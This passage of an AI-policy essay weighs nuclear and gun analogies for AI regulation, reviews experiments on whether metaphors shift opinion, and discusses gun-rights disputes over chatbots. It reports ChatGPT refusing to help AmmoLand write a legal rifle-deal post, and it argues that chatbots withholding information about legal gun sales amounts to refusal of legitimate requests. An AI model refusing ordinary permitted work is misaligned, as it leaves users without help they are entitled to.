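- International security: Some authors adapt the theory of deterrence. In one proposal, rival powers would hold back from racing to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centers.
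- International institutions: Many works consider an "IAEA for AI", but most stress that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Several would have inspectors track chips instead.
- Domestic safety: These works borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and other risky industries. One would make developers show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance.

Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed plans to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One failed plan was the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's lead. China might see an AI treaty that froze today's rankings as a similar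 attempt.

This is a reasonable but modest defense of the analogy. The review mostly covers people who had already found the comparison worthwhile, since authors who consider it useless rarely write papers drawing lessons from it. Hatz also counts it as a valuable lesson when a nuclear policy turns out *not* to suit AI, but by that standard nearly any comparison would be valuable, including one with guns. Even when an analogy helps people think of a policy, they still need to justify the policy separately.

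The debate over AI liability could use one idea from nuclear law. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited how much reactor owners can owe after an accident. In return, owners must carry insurance and contribute to a common pool if the damage exceeds their coverage. Hatz cites work that treats such rules as a precedent for dealing with AI disasters. Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would limit lawsuits over AI disasters without guaranteeing the victims any money.

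The nuclear analogy is weakest on copying. Hatz notes that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Encryption is a better comparison for copying. Officials could measure an encryption program's strength by the length of its key, much as they might measure a model by its training compute, but export licenses couldn't keep the methods from spreading. However, a good programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, while a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute to train. Encryption therefore resembles AI only after someone publishes the weights. Until then, a government can still regulate a handful of companies.

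### Does the choice of comparison change minds?

Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI argues that the metaphors policymakers choose could determine the shape of AI policy, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. Psychologists have tested a similar idea about crime.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read the same statistics but were told crime was a virus infecting the city. Among students who gave a usable answer, 74% of the beast group proposed tougher enforcement rather than social reform, compared with 56% of the virus group. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them. In a second experiment, with 253 people, changing a single word produced a similar gap.

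Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce this. They ran four experiments with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version of the report that just called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's views before they read it. Readers moved toward enforcement whichever version they saw.

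Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people used to see neighborhood watch programs, one of the possible answers, as enforcement, but by 2014 saw them more as reform. Counting them as reform brought back a small effect, with 34.0% of the beast group choosing enforcement, against 29.6% of the virus group. Reclassifying an answer after a failed replication is risky, because researchers who try enough classifications will eventually find one that produces an effect.

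In their next, cleaner experiment, 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. Political party made a much bigger difference, with 70.7% of Republicans choosing patrols but only 48.8% of Democrats. The 2011 paper had reported that a metaphor could matter more than party. A metaphor can probably shift opinion on a policy, but only by a few percentage points, and not every time.

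The evidence on AI is thinner. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment in which 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose bad advice put people in the hospital. One version described the chatbot as acting by itself, and the other as a tool that a company had made. In a statistical model that accounted for students' experience with AI, the first version reduced blame on the company. But on average, students who read that version blamed the company slightly more, 72 out of 100 against 69. This is weak support for the idea that calling AI a tool, as the gun comparison does, leads people to blame its maker more.

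Other studies have tested the tone or theme of a message. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that good news about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues) found that people supported AI more after seeing it presented as social progress than as a Pandora's box. In message tests on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons may therefore persuade few voters.

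None of these experiments compared AI with a gun, a car, a drug or a reactor. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists seven metaphors that researchers tried out in interviews to explain bias, including an amplifier, steroids and a rigged game, but none was a weapon.

Researchers could test the comparisons directly with a simple experiment. They would describe the same AI licensing bill to three groups, comparing it with gun licensing for one, with drug approval for another and with nothing for the third. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the two-choice crime experiment, they would need about 660 people in each group. They should also analyze Republicans and Democrats separately, because a comparison that raised support in one party and lowered it in the other could leave average support unchanged.

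### The political cost of the gun comparison

Comparing AI to guns risks repelling one party in the United States, where most Democrats want stricter gun laws and most Republicans don't. AI regulation divides people less. CISSM (2025), a research center at the University of Maryland, reported that majorities in both parties favored five proposals before Congress for regulating AI, although people were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no link between political ideology and support for AI regulation in a survey of seven countries, though the combined result could hide a divide in one of them.

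AI companies have been drawn into the argument over guns anyway. In June, Democrats on the House Gun Violence Prevention Task Force wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the risks of chatbots (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Valerie Foushee, Mike Thompson, Gun Violence Prevention Task Force Press AI*, 2026). In late September, Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, published recommendations for restricting the help that chatbots give with firearms.

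The day after Everytown's AI report, ChatGPT refused to help the gun-rights site AmmoLand write a post advertising a deal on a rifle. It had completed one about ammunition five days earlier. AmmoLand's October article, which JPFO reposted as *ChatGPT Refused AmmoLand Gun Deal Post One Day After Everytown’s AI Report* (2026), emphasizes the timing. But the refusal also came on the date listed on OpenAI's updated commerce policies, which exclude guns and ammunition from its shopping features. Chatbots can also answer the same request differently on different days. Repeating both requests many times would have given AmmoLand better evidence.

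Gun-rights writers were already suspicious of AI companies. In April, Bearing Arms' *How AI May Undermine Second Amendment Rights* (2026) complained that nearly all the chatbots in one test had said that Australia's homicide rate fell after its 1996 gun reform, which the article considered false. The rate is well below its mid-1990s level, though it is unsettled whether the reform caused the fall.

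The suspicion grew in the fall. In October, *Can AI Developers Be Trusted on 2A Rights?* (Miller, 2026), a column in the conservative outlet Townhall, raised the possibility of political bias among developers. In November, Knighton (2026) returned to the subject under the headline *Gun Control Groups Want to Decide What AI Can Tell You*, which presents Everytown's campaign as an attempt to control information.

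On December 3, a group called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for five "commonsense safeguards". Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letters, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). One safeguard would stop chatbots from explaining how to modify a gun illegally, buy one without a background check or build one that police can't trace. Another would switch a chatbot into a crisis mode if someone interested in guns showed violent or suicidal intent, and the user couldn't turn that mode off by claiming to be role-playing.

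Of these two requests, the crisis mode should be easier to defend to gun owners, because it depends on signs that a person is in danger. A chatbot that refused to discuss private sales without background checks, or homemade guns without serial numbers, would be withholding accurate information about things that are often legal, which is what gun-rights advocates fear.

This dispute is about what chatbots tell people about guns, not whether AI should be regulated like guns. But because of it, many gun owners have now heard of AI safeguards as something gun-control groups want. If supporters of AI licensing also present their plan as gun control for AI, they may lose people who would otherwise agree with them. For example, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, voted against the 2022 law that required more gun sellers to get a license, but proposed licenses for AI developers the next year.
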